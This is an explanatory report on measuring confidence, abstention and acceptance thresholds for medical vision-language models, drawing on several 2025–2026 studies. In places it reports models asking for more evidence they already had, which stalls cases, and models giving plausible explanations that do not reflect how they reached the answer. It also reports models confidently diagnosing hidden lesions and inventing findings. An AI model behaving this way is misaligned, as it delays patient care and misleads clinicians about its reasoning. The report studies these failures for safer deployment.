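In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in dermatology. They masked the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical VLM from Google, for a diagnosis. The model failed to abstain on 88% of the images and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In one example, it gave the same wrong diagnosis and explanation for a masked melanoma as for a visible one.

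When the researchers then told the model to describe the lesion's visible features before deciding, abstention rose from 12% to 72%. The instruction also improved accuracy on ordinary images, so the model probably wasn't just refusing more often on all images. The instruction is easy to add, but the model still diagnosed 56 of the 200 hidden lesions. An image-quality check that looks for a visible lesion would have to catch those.

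### Why a fluent answer doesn't show that the model used the image

A language model has learned from its training text which findings are common and how reports describe them, so it can write a convincing sentence about a pneumothorax from the question alone. Its explanation doesn't settle whether it used the image. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* that VLMs often produce plausible reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer.

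High accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A text-only model, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% without seeing the images, higher than two of the five vision-language models. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was present, because it answered yes to nearly every question.

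The blank-image test is the simplest way to look for this. The tester keeps each question fixed, removes the image or replaces it with random noise or an unrelated photograph, and counts how many questions the model still gets right. In MedVIGIL, GPT-5.5's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 75.0% to 5.3% when the image was removed. Random guessing would give 20%, so the model was probably choosing the refusal option. Gemini 3 Flash still got 36.0% right, which suggests that it could infer some answers from the wording of the questions and options.

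Results on yes-or-no questions need more careful interpretation. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with a noise image or a photograph of a cat. Three VLMs that do use X-rays then said no whenever they answered a question about a finding. Because "no" was often correct, they still correctly answered between 25% and 41% of the questions they had got right with the real X-ray. The blank-image test mostly showed each model's default answer and how often that answer was right.

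Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem. The procedure is:

1. Collect the questions that the model answers correctly with the original X-ray.
2. Replace each X-ray with one from another patient who has the same finding, or who also lacks it, and count the answers that change.
3. Replace it with an X-ray for which the correct answer is the opposite, and count again.
4. Subtract the first percentage from the second.

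A perfect reader would change no answers in step 2 and all of them in step 3, for a difference of 100 points. A model that ignores the image would score zero, whatever its default answer.

| System | Changed when the correct answer was the opposite | Changed when the correct answer was the same | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with a classifier (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
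| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when it should have kept them as when it should have changed them. Even the two better VLMs kept about half of the answers that the new X-ray made wrong. The test is also slightly lenient, because X-rays with and without a finding differ in other ways, such as the tubes and lines that sicker patients have, and a model might respond to those instead.

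A confidence threshold won't filter out answers that depend little on the image. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers that changed when the region was covered had an average confidence of 82.3%, compared with 93.5% for those that stayed the same. Some of the unchanged answers may be easy cases with evidence elsewhere on the film. Still, a high threshold would tend to favour the answers that depended least on the marked region.

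The swap test needs labelled X-rays, so a hospital would run it before choosing a model. The blank-image test could run on every live case, flagging any answer that stays the same without the image. That would also flag many correct "no" answers, since "no" is the default for several of these models.

### When to ask and when to hand off

In *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, the system asks for clarification when the input is corrupted and abstains when the input is sound but the answer is doubtful. The researchers also trained a small network on the VLM's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is reliable. It needed fewer than 500 labelled examples and raised the AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over the scores based on spread of probability. Its estimates would help the system decide when to stop, but the hospital still has to write the rule for what happens after it stops.

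Models can make that choice badly. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three text-only language models on 50 synthetic patient cases, showing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, they did not all choose the same action. Even when shown all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more half the time. The models weren't told how much evidence remained, but a hospital system that behaved this way would leave cases waiting for information that doesn't exist.

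Asking did little for accuracy either. Qwen diagnosed correctly 43.8% of the time when it chose which fact to see and 38.1% when the researchers picked one at random, a difference that could be chance. Yang and Wu also compared the three-way choice with a version in which Qwen could only decide or abstain. The option to ask or defer prevented 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 correct ones. It also turned 15 of 63 abstentions into correct diagnoses. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses changed by only one percentage point.

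The patients were invented and there were no images, so the numbers won't apply to radiology. Still, they give some reason to set the rule outside the model. The system should ask once, only for a named item that someone can supply, such as which side the pain is on, and hand off if that doesn't settle the case. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) judges text-only systems on the number of exchanges as well as on accuracy, which makes sense because every request delays the patient.

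### Stopping too many good cases

Over-abstention means withholding answers on cases the model could have answered correctly. Suppose 20 of a day's 1,000 films are unusable, and the checks catch 18 of them but also stop 5% of the other 980. The checks then stop 67 films, 49 of them usable. If the hospital would have accepted the model's answer on 80% of those 49, clinicians have 39 extra films to read. At the error rates in the earlier invented example, those readings would also add nearly one error.

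To measure over-abstention, a hospital can run the whole system on labelled cases with usable images and sound questions and calculate the share it stops. It should also record the answers the model would have given in the stopped cases, without showing them to anyone, to see how many were right. The hospital should report the share of usable cases stopped alongside the share of faulty inputs that get through, because a system could block every faulty input by stopping everything.

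Current models mostly err by answering when they should abstain. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues removed the right answer from medical multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain", which models almost never chose. In a smaller MedVIGIL experiment with 80 cases, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of intact images and 58.8% of those with the key region fully hidden, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3.8% and 57.5%. In the tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B declined 53 of 2,548 questions about real X-rays. It declined 1,599 of 1,852 when shown the cat, but only 840 of 1,852 when shown noise.

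Over-abstention is therefore more likely to come from strict checks and thresholds than from the model. One remedy is to look for more evidence before abstaining. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) had a language model ask a VLM related questions when the VLM's first answer had low confidence. If enough confident replies supported the first answer, the system gave it. This let three VLMs answer up to 20% more questions about everyday images with no loss of accuracy. The method would need testing on masked images before medical use, because a model that produces an explanation for a hidden lesion could also produce false supporting evidence.

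## Choosing a measure of the model's confidence

Once an image and a question pass the input checks, the system needs a confidence score to compare with the acceptance threshold. Engineers can get this score from a VLM in five main ways, which differ in the access to the model they need and in how many times the model has to run. The most important criterion for choosing among them is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, because the usual recalibration doesn't change that ranking.

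### Five ways to compute a score

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain because it works through any chat interface and needs no second run. It can fail completely with a model that has learned to reply with only an answer. When Tang and Chen added a request for probabilities to the prompt of one such model, none of its 726 replies contained a usable probability.

For a yes-or-no question, the engineer can instead use the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescaled as described earlier. Longer answers are harder, because multiplying all the token probabilities penalises them for their length. *Adapt or Calibrate* therefore averages the logarithms of the probabilities, but this can hide low confidence in the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes "There is a left pneumothorax" with a probability of 0.55 for "left" and 0.99 for each of the other four words. The whole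 sentence has a probability of 0.53, but the average per word is 0.88, even though the model is only slightly more than 50% confident about which lung has collapsed.

A related score, entropy, uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just the chosen one. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the options, which equals zero when one option has all the probability and one bit when two options share it equally. Both scores take almost no extra computation, but the provider has to expose the probabilities. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one experiment because OpenAI did not expose their token probabilities.

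The engineer can also show the model its own answer in a second prompt and ask whether the answer is true. The probability the model assigns to "true" is called P(True). If the provider hides token probabilities, the engineer can ask the model for a rating from 0 to 100 instead.

Measuring confidence by agreement requires running the model many times per question. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) had each model answer every question 20 times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. The more often an answer recurs, the higher its score. For a one-word answer with no reasoning before it, this mostly re-estimates the token probability, using 20 runs instead of one. It adds more when the model reasons first or writes freely, because the reasoning or text can then differ between runs. Rewording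 the question, as *Adapt or Calibrate* did with ten paraphrases, also catches answers that depend on the phrasing.

The last option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the VLM's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. It needs open weights and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate* trained its probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, because hospitals often start without medical labels. One of these probes, BICR, learns from the difference between the activations for the real image and for a blank one.

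### One answer on which the scores disagree

Suppose the model answers "no" when the doctor asks whether the breathless man's X-ray shows a pneumothorax. The scores below are invented.

| Score | Access needed | Extra runs | Value for this "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Chat interface | None | 0.95 |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | 0.62 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 1 | 0.71 |
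| Agreement | Chat interface | 19 | 0.60 (12 of 20 answers) |
| Probe | Open weights | Usually none | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.90 on stated confidence, the system accepts the "no" and the man may go untreated for a collapsed lung, whereas with the same threshold on token probability, a radiologist reads the film. The entropy of a 62–38 split is 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two options.

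A model may write "95" as its confidence in its reading of a film while the token probability of its answer is 0.62. The two scores have different scales and need separate thresholds, so this disagreement alone doesn't show which is better. But if the model writes "95" beside nearly every answer, its stated confidence can't distinguish this film from the others, whereas a token probability of 0.62 might be among the lowest of the day.

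### No score ranks best everywhere

*Adapt or Calibrate* compared nine confidence scores on five general-purpose open-weight VLMs. The table gives results for seven of the scores on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-ray, CT and MRI images, and on PATH-VQA, which covers pathology images. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

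| Score | AUROC, radiology | AUROC, pathology | Calibration error, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.66 | 0.65 | Not a probability |
| Average token entropy | 0.66 | 0.65 | Not a probability |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 24% |
| Self-rating in a second run | 0.63 | 0.57 | 30% |
| Ten paraphrases | 0.63 | 0.64 | 15% |
| InternalInspector (probe) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 3% |
| BICR (probe) | 0.70 | 0.59 | 20% |

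These rankings are all weak, with no AUROC above 0.70. The probes do best on radiology but do worse than the token scores on pathology, and no score was best in more than five of the 15 model-dataset pairs. Neither AUROC nor calibration error predicted how many answers a hospital could accept under a statistical guarantee.

The best measure can differ even between two models of the same size. On yes-or-no and similar closed questions, Byun and colleagues found that agreement ranked InternVL3-8B's answers better than stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.52). For Qwen3-VL-8B, stated confidence did better (0.60 against 0.55).

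A good confidence score should also fall when the model hasn't used the image. *Adapt or Calibrate* tested this by replacing medical images with unrelated photographs and examining the answers that stayed the same. On the broadest of its three datasets, only P(True) was lower for those answers. None of the trained probes gave them lower scores, including the one built around blank images.

### Stated confidence on 3,888 brain MRI slices

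Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested stated confidence as a hospital would use it. Their November 2026 study used 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. Eight open-weight VLMs, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, classified one slice at a time by whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality. Two were reasoning models, which generate reasoning text before they answer. A slice from a patient counted as positive if specialists' outlines of tumour or treatment-related change covered at least 25 square millimetres of it.

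The models did poorly at the task. They found between 4% and 69% of the positive slices, and none reached an average of 70% across positive and negative slices from the patients. Their confidence barely reflected this. MedGemma-4B's confidence averaged 0.95, although it missed 58% of the positive slices.

The researchers then tried every possible threshold on the glioma patients' slices. The table gives the largest share of slices that each of four models could keep while staying within the error budget. The last column gives the same figure for a cruder rule that ignores confidence and accepts every "yes", every "no" or every answer, whichever keeps the most slices.

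| Model | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget | 20% budget, ignoring confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0 | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 57.8% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (reasoning) | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.2% |

The other four models also kept nothing at the 5% budget, and at most 3.4% at the 20% budget. For Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B, a hospital would have done better at the 20% budget by ignoring confidence and accepting every "yes". Stated confidence worked best for Qwen3.6-27B. The error rate across all its "yes" answers was just over the 20% budget, and a confidence threshold removed enough errors to meet it.

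Confidence was also of little use for flagging small lesions, which are easy to miss. Qwen3.6-27B detected the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was 0.96 for the largest and 0.95 for the smallest.

The labels are the most serious reason to doubt the 5% result. Specialists drew the outlines using several types of scan, so a lesion they marked may be invisible on the single slice the model saw. A treated brain can also look abnormal outside the outlines. If more than a few per cent of the labels don't match what the slice shows, even an excellent model might fail to meet the 5% limit. As a partial check, the researchers retested four models on only those slices with at least 400 square millimetres of marked tissue, or with none within 10 millimetres. Still no threshold met the 5% limit. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B's coverage rose from 24% to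 31%. Having a radiologist read the slices would be a better check, but nobody has done this yet.

### When confidence follows the answer given

A model may state one answer more confidently than the other. Suppose a model gives every "yes" a confidence of 0.95 and every "no" a confidence of 0.90, finds 60% of tumours, and answers "no" on 70% of tumour-free slices. The table shows this model's results on two invented sets of 100 slices.

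| | 70 slices with tumour | 10 slices with tumour |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", confidence 0.95 | 42 right, 9 wrong | 6 right, 27 wrong |
| "No", confidence 0.90 | 21 right, 28 wrong | 63 right, 4 wrong |
| Average confidence when right | 0.933 | 0.904 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.912 | 0.944 |

Right answers have higher average confidence than wrong ones in the first set, which makes confidence look informative, but they have lower average confidence in the second. The model is the same in both sets, and its confidence can't separate a right "yes" from a wrong one in either. A threshold of 0.93 accepts all the "yes" answers in both sets, though 18% of them are wrong in the first and 82% in the second.

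Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect from real knowledge of errors by splitting the covariance, a measure of how far confidence and correctness rise and fall together. If q is the share of "yes" answers, then:

covariance = q × (1 − q) × (average confidence in "yes" − average confidence in "no") × (accuracy of "yes" − accuracy of "no") + covariance within each answer

The within-answer part is the covariance among the "yes" answers times q, plus the covariance among the "no" answers times 1 − q. It is zero in the invented case because all the "yes" answers share one score and all the "no" answers share another. The first part is 0.51 × 0.49 × 0.05 × (0.82 − 0.43), or about 0.005, in the first set and 0.33 × 0.67 × 0.05 × (0.18 − 0.94), or about −0.008, in the second. The sign changes because "yes" is the more reliable answer in the first set but the less reliable one in the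 second.

In the real data, the correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the glioma patients and the healthy volunteers for all eight models, though for two of them it was close to zero in the patients. Some reversal is expected because every "yes" about a healthy volunteer counts as wrong. The two groups' images also came from different scanners. The researchers therefore recalculated the results for the glioma slices alone as if only 10% were positive, holding each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed. The error rate of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers rose from 17% to 81%.

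The explanation is less well supported than the reversal, because the researchers had the averages they needed for only four models, and one of those, InternVL2.5-8B, didn't fit the pattern. They call this part of the analysis exploratory.

A hospital can check for the problem by comparing the model's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, separately for "yes" and "no" answers. Gemma-4-12B's average confidence in a "no" was 0.905 whether the answer was right or wrong. The cases used for the check also have to include enough disease. InternVL2.5-8B met a 5% budget on the healthy volunteers without handing off any slices, but it missed 58% of the positive slices in the patients.

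### Why temperature scaling leaves the ranking alone

Temperature scaling is a common cure for overconfidence. An engineer uses labelled cases to find one number, the temperature T, that brings confidence closest to accuracy. For a yes-or-no answer, the method raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2 it takes their square root:

- A confidence of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.4 to 1, or 0.81.
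- A confidence of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75.

Both figures are now more modest, but if the first answer was wrong and the second right, the wrong one still scores higher. A threshold of 0.93 on the old scale accepts the same cases as one of 0.785 on the new scale. (With three or more options, scaling the whole distribution can reorder some cases, because the result also depends on how the other options share the remaining probability. It still brings in no new information about the image.)

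Byun and colleagues found the same limit with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. Across models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the calibration error of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.42 to 0.04. But for Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC on those questions stayed at 0.710, so the scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones no better than before.

Fitting separate corrections for "yes" and "no" would change how the answers rank by confidence. In the first invented set, every "yes" would get a confidence of 0.82 and every "no" 0.43. In the second, every "yes" would get 0.18 and every "no" 0.94. These values are just the accuracy of each answer in that set, so a correction learned on one set would do harm on the other.

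A better ranking needs new information about each case. Byun and colleagues got some by altering the image and measuring how much the model's output changed. They reasoned that an answer that ignores the image is more likely to be wrong. Combining this signal with the original confidence raised the AUROC by 5.3 points on average over eight models, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open-ended questions. In that setting, InternVL3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The gain is worthwhile for a few extra runs, although the method did little for stated confidence on closed questions.

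### Training a model to output probabilities

Tang and Chen's model, OmniMed-Jev, has the strongest calibration results. Its prompt lists the possible answers, each followed by a marker. A small added network reads the model's activations at every marker and scores each answer. The model then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network trains directly on these probabilities, and the model never writes its answer as text. For a chest X-ray, the model instead gives a separate yes-or-no probability for each of 13 or 14 findings.

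Tang and Chen trained two versions of MedGemma-1.5-4B on the same 23,558 examples. They trained the first in this way and the second to write its answers as usual, then reconstructed the second version's probabilities from its tokens. The first version's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the second, when naming the tissue or organ in an image, and 0.01 compared with 0.30 for chest X-ray findings. The improvement was smaller for estimates such as how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, where the error was 0.09 compared with 0.13.

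With probabilities this accurate, a hospital could apply the limits on error risk described earlier almost directly. If its policy accepts answers with up to a 6% chance of error, the confidence threshold is 0.94.

Averaged over every level of coverage, selective risk on chest X-ray findings fell from 0.247 for the ordinary model to 0.013 for OmniMed-Jev. This is weaker evidence of better ranking than it appears, because most of the gap reflects accuracy. The option with the highest reconstructed probability was right only 52% of the time, compared with 94% for OmniMed-Jev. The reconstruction was also less accurate in image classification, where its top option was right on 110 of 200 images, although the ordinary model's written answers were right on 127 and OmniMed-Jev's on 128. Resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between low-confidence and high-confidence answers, was similar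 on that task (0.094 for the ordinary model and 0.086 for OmniMed-Jev).

All the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so we don't know how reliable the probabilities are for images from other sources. OmniMed-Jev was also trained on far more signals per image, and Tang and Chen acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of the new output format. The method doesn't cover free-text reports, which have no list of possible answers.

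Ordinary token probabilities can improve with training too. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite a 3-D brain MRI model whose calibrated token probabilities supported useful abstention after fine-tuning. They conclude that the problem lies in the stated confidence of models without such training, not in confidence estimation in general.

### Giving the model an option to abstain

Instead of using a confidence score, a designer could add "I abstain" to the list of answers. Machcha and colleagues tested this on text-only medical exam questions. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with the abstain option added, one missing details needed to answer it, and one with both changes.

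One study measured uncertainty by counting the answers the model couldn't rule out. It used 30% of the questions to set a cut-off on the option probabilities, so that the answers above it include the right one at least 90% of the time. The model counts as confident on a question if only one answer is above the cut-off, and as uncertain if three are. The 90% applies to all questions together, so a hospital that accepted only the single-answer cases would have no guarantee about the error rate among them.

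Adding the abstain option raised uncertainty much more than removing essential details did. Some of the increase may occur simply because an extra option takes a share of the probability. Even so, the models seem to respond more to the format of the question than to missing information, which is the reason they should abstain. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

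OmniMed-Jev did worse. When Tang and Chen added "none" to its lists of answers, it gave "none" an average probability of 0.40 on decisions it got right and 0.17 on those it got wrong. A rule that handed off cases with a high probability of "none" would have sent clinicians mostly cases the model got right. Tang and Chen report this result as unexplained.

Models that are more willing to abstain also aren't necessarily more reliable in other ways. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 75% of images that weren't brain scans, the best of six models, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B abstained on 37%. But Gemma-4-12B was among the most overconfident when wrong, and it invented findings in 13% of its open-ended answers about unsuitable images. An abstain option is therefore worth including as one more way to trigger a handoff, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to catch errors.

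### How far the results carry over to frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are small by current standards. RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, covers larger ones. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases, ahead of a full scientific paper. Each model either gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answered "I don't know". A right answer at high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer at high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

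Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score among the models, 758, although Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand over. Several leading commercial models confidently misdiagnosed many cases. The open-weight and medical models tried nearly every case and were often wrong.

The scoring penalizes errors less than a hospital would. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model could score well this way and still be useless where the error rate must be no more than 10%.

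Accuracy on such cases has risen quickly. In the first version of the test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the best model correctly diagnosed about 30% of cases and radiologists 83%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Coverage figures such as Gemma-4-12B's 24.4% therefore probably understate what a frontier model could achieve, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to filter out.

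Overconfidence is more likely to persist. Byun and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 56% to 65% between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, while the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at 30 points. The RadLE 2.0 results suggest that much larger models are also overconfident. The reversal between populations could affect a model of any size if its stated confidence is higher for one answer than for the other.

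Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which covers newer models, scores how safely 20 models handle 900 patient cases, including whether they escalate them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, with no clear lead over the next four models, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a rule that escalates every patient. AI systems, including some of the ranked models, wrote the reference answers, and a clinician check was still under way. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a confidence score can separate correct image readings from incorrect ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which tested 34 models on text-only radiology questions, warns against applying its overconfidence rates to work with images.

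With an open-weight model, a hospital can start with token probability, which takes almost no extra computation, and add a probe if it has enough labelled cases. With a closed model that doesn't provide token probabilities, the main alternative to stated confidence is agreement across repeated and reworded questions, which requires many more runs. In both cases, the hospital should record several scores for the same labelled cases and check how well each one ranks right answers above wrong ones, separately for "yes" and "no" answers. It should keep the score that lets it accept the most answers within its error budget, provided that score beats a rule that ignores confidence.

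## Setting the acceptance threshold with local labelled cases

In the earlier table of ten radiographs, a threshold of 0.95 on score B accepted seven answers, all correct. That is weak evidence that the threshold is safe. If its true selective risk were 20%, the model would still get all seven right 21% of the time, because 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

Searching for the best threshold adds a second problem. Suppose an engineer tries 100 thresholds on past cases and keeps the one that accepts the most answers with an observed error rate within the budget. Often, that threshold was just lucky on those cases. In *Adapt or Calibrate*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose thresholds this way and then tested them on new questions. The error rate exceeded the 20% budget for 409 of the 778 thresholds. This method should fail about half the time, because it picks a threshold whose observed error rate is just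 within the budget, and the true error rate is then about as likely to be above the budget as below it.

A fixed cut-off, which needs no labelled cases, isn't safe either. The researchers also tested a rule that accepted every answer to which a trained probe gave a confidence of at least 0.8. The rule accepted at least one answer in 28 combinations of model, dataset and probe, and in 12 of them more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. In the worst combination, 72% were wrong.

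### The Learn-then-Test procedure

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out a method that allows for both problems in *Learn then Test* (2021). It treats every threshold as unsafe until labelled cases show otherwise. A hospital would apply it like this:

1. Fix the error budget, say 5%, and the acceptable chance of certifying an unsafe threshold, also usually 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at any labels.
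3. Run the model on a random sample of local cases with known answers. For each candidate, count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on each candidate's true selective risk.
5. Correct for the number of candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of a mistake equally among them, so each of 100 candidates gets 0.05%.
6. Keep the candidates whose upper bound is within the budget, and use the one that accepts the most answers. If none passes, accept nothing.

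If k of n accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound in step 4 is the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors would still be plausible, meaning that their probability is at least the share of the 5% that the candidate received in step 5.

The table shows an invented sample of 1,000 labelled chest X-rays with four candidates, so each one gets 1.25%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Within a 5% budget? |
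|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.0% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 400 | 9 | 2.3% | 4.5% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 6.2% | No |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 7.0% | No |

An engineer who looked only at observed errors would choose a threshold of 0.80 and accept 80% of the answers. Learn-then-Test gives a threshold of 0.95, with a certified coverage of 40%. Part of the difference comes from the small sample. With five times as many X-rays and the same error rates, the error bound for 0.90 would fall to 4.9%, and the hospital could accept 60% of the answers.

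The 95% confidence means that if many hospitals followed this procedure, at most one in 20 would end up with a threshold whose true selective risk was over budget. In *Adapt or Calibrate*, only one of 210 certified thresholds had an error rate above the 20% budget on new questions, at 20.3%. Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that this kind of control doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the model is bad, the procedure will certify little or no coverage.

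A hospital can avoid the Bonferroni correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It starts with the strictest threshold, runs each test at the full 5% significance level, and stops at the first failure. If the strictest threshold accepts too few cases to pass its test, the search ends immediately.

Comparing several confidence scores also counts as testing. If the hospital tries five scores with 100 thresholds each and keeps the best result, it has run 500 tests and must correct for all of them. Alternatively, it can choose the score on one set of labelled cases and certify the threshold on another.

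### How many labelled cases a limit needs

The hospital needs the fewest accepted cases when the model makes no errors on them. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − limit)ⁿ, and the hospital needs this chance to be no more than 5%. For a 5% error limit, that takes 59 accepted cases without an error, since 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. With 100 candidate thresholds, the chance must be no more than 0.05%, which takes 149 cases.

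| Error budget | Accepted cases, one threshold | Accepted cases, 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |

Testing many thresholds increases the required sample less than setting a stricter limit does. Going from one threshold to 100 multiplies the sample by about 2.5, and going from 100 to 500 raises it only from 149 to 180 cases. Cutting the limit from 5% to 1% multiplies the sample by five.

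Each error among the accepted answers raises the number of cases needed. For one threshold and a 5% limit, that number rises from 59 with no errors to 93 with one and 124 with two. These counts include only accepted answers, so a threshold that accepts one film in five needs 745 labelled films to yield 149 accepted ones.

Separate limits for "normal" and "abnormal" answers need separate samples. To show that no more than 0.3% of its accepted "normal" answers are missed cancers, a screening programme needs about 1,000 such answers with no misses, even if it tests only one threshold. Rare diseases require even more labelling. To show that a model misses no more than 5% of pneumothoraces, a hospital needs at least 59 cases, all of which the model detects. If one film in 50 shows a pneumothorax, the hospital must label about 2,950 films to find that many. It could pull known cases from its archive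 instead, but it couldn't use that enriched sample to estimate selective risk, because pneumothoraces would be overrepresented.

In the invented example, clinicians label 1,000 films by reading each one once, and a rule that accepts 400 films a day saves that many readings in under three days. But if clinicians err on 4% of films, 4% of the labels are wrong, and a perfect model would then seem to err on about 4% of films, against a limit of 5%. Strict limits therefore need better labels, such as agreement between several radiologists or a follow-up CT scan. The hospital also has to repeat the readings when it changes the model or the confidence score, because a certificate applies only to the combination that was tested.

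### What local labels bought on medical image questions

*Adapt or Calibrate* measured certified coverage for the nine confidence scores and five open VLMs described earlier on the public datasets SLAKE, PATH-VQA and GMAI-MMBench. GMAI-MMBench contains 21,748 multiple-choice questions from more than 40 clinical tasks. The researchers certified thresholds on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. They chose budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% as illustrations, with no clinical basis.

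The answers from all five models were first pooled, so one threshold applied to all of them. At a 20% budget, the best score certified 11.5% of the SLAKE answers and 7.1% of the GMAI-MMBench answers. None of the nine scores certified any PATH-VQA answers.

The pooled figures understate what a hospital could achieve, because it would normally run one model and certify that model alone. On SLAKE, the best available score certified 47.8% of answers for InternVL3.5-14B, 50.7% for Gemma-3-27B and 54.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the three most accurate models. The other two models were right about half the time, and the score certified 5.0% of answers for DeepSeek-VL2 and none for LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

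Coverage fell quickly as the budget tightened. At 10%, the best single-model coverage was 26.9%, again on SLAKE. At 5%, none of the 462 tested combinations of model, dataset, score and number of labels produced a certificate.

The arithmetic partly explains this. The study's bound for single models is slightly more cautious than the exact one, so a 5% certificate required at least 168 accepted answers, even with no errors among them. SLAKE provided 1,047 labelled questions, so a model's most confident 16% of answers had to contain no errors, or a larger group had to contain very few.

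Label quality may account for some of the rest. GPT-5-mini, a language model, marked the answers right or wrong. A human annotator who checked 200 free-text answers overturned six of the 100 that GPT-5-mini had marked wrong and one of the 100 it had marked right. So a few of the errors that blocked a strict certificate may have been right answers. However, the annotator wasn't a clinician, and no clinician checked the labels.

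The accepted answers also tended to be the less important ones. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the SLAKE answers but only 5.3% of those the BICR probe accepted at the loosest threshold that kept observed error within 20%. Weighting high-harm questions nine times as heavily as low-harm ones roughly halved the attainable coverage. A language model drafted these harm levels and the researchers reviewed them, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a hospital should check which questions make up its certified coverage, because automatically answering questions like "Is this an MRI scan?" saves little work.

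### Improving the score or certifying the threshold

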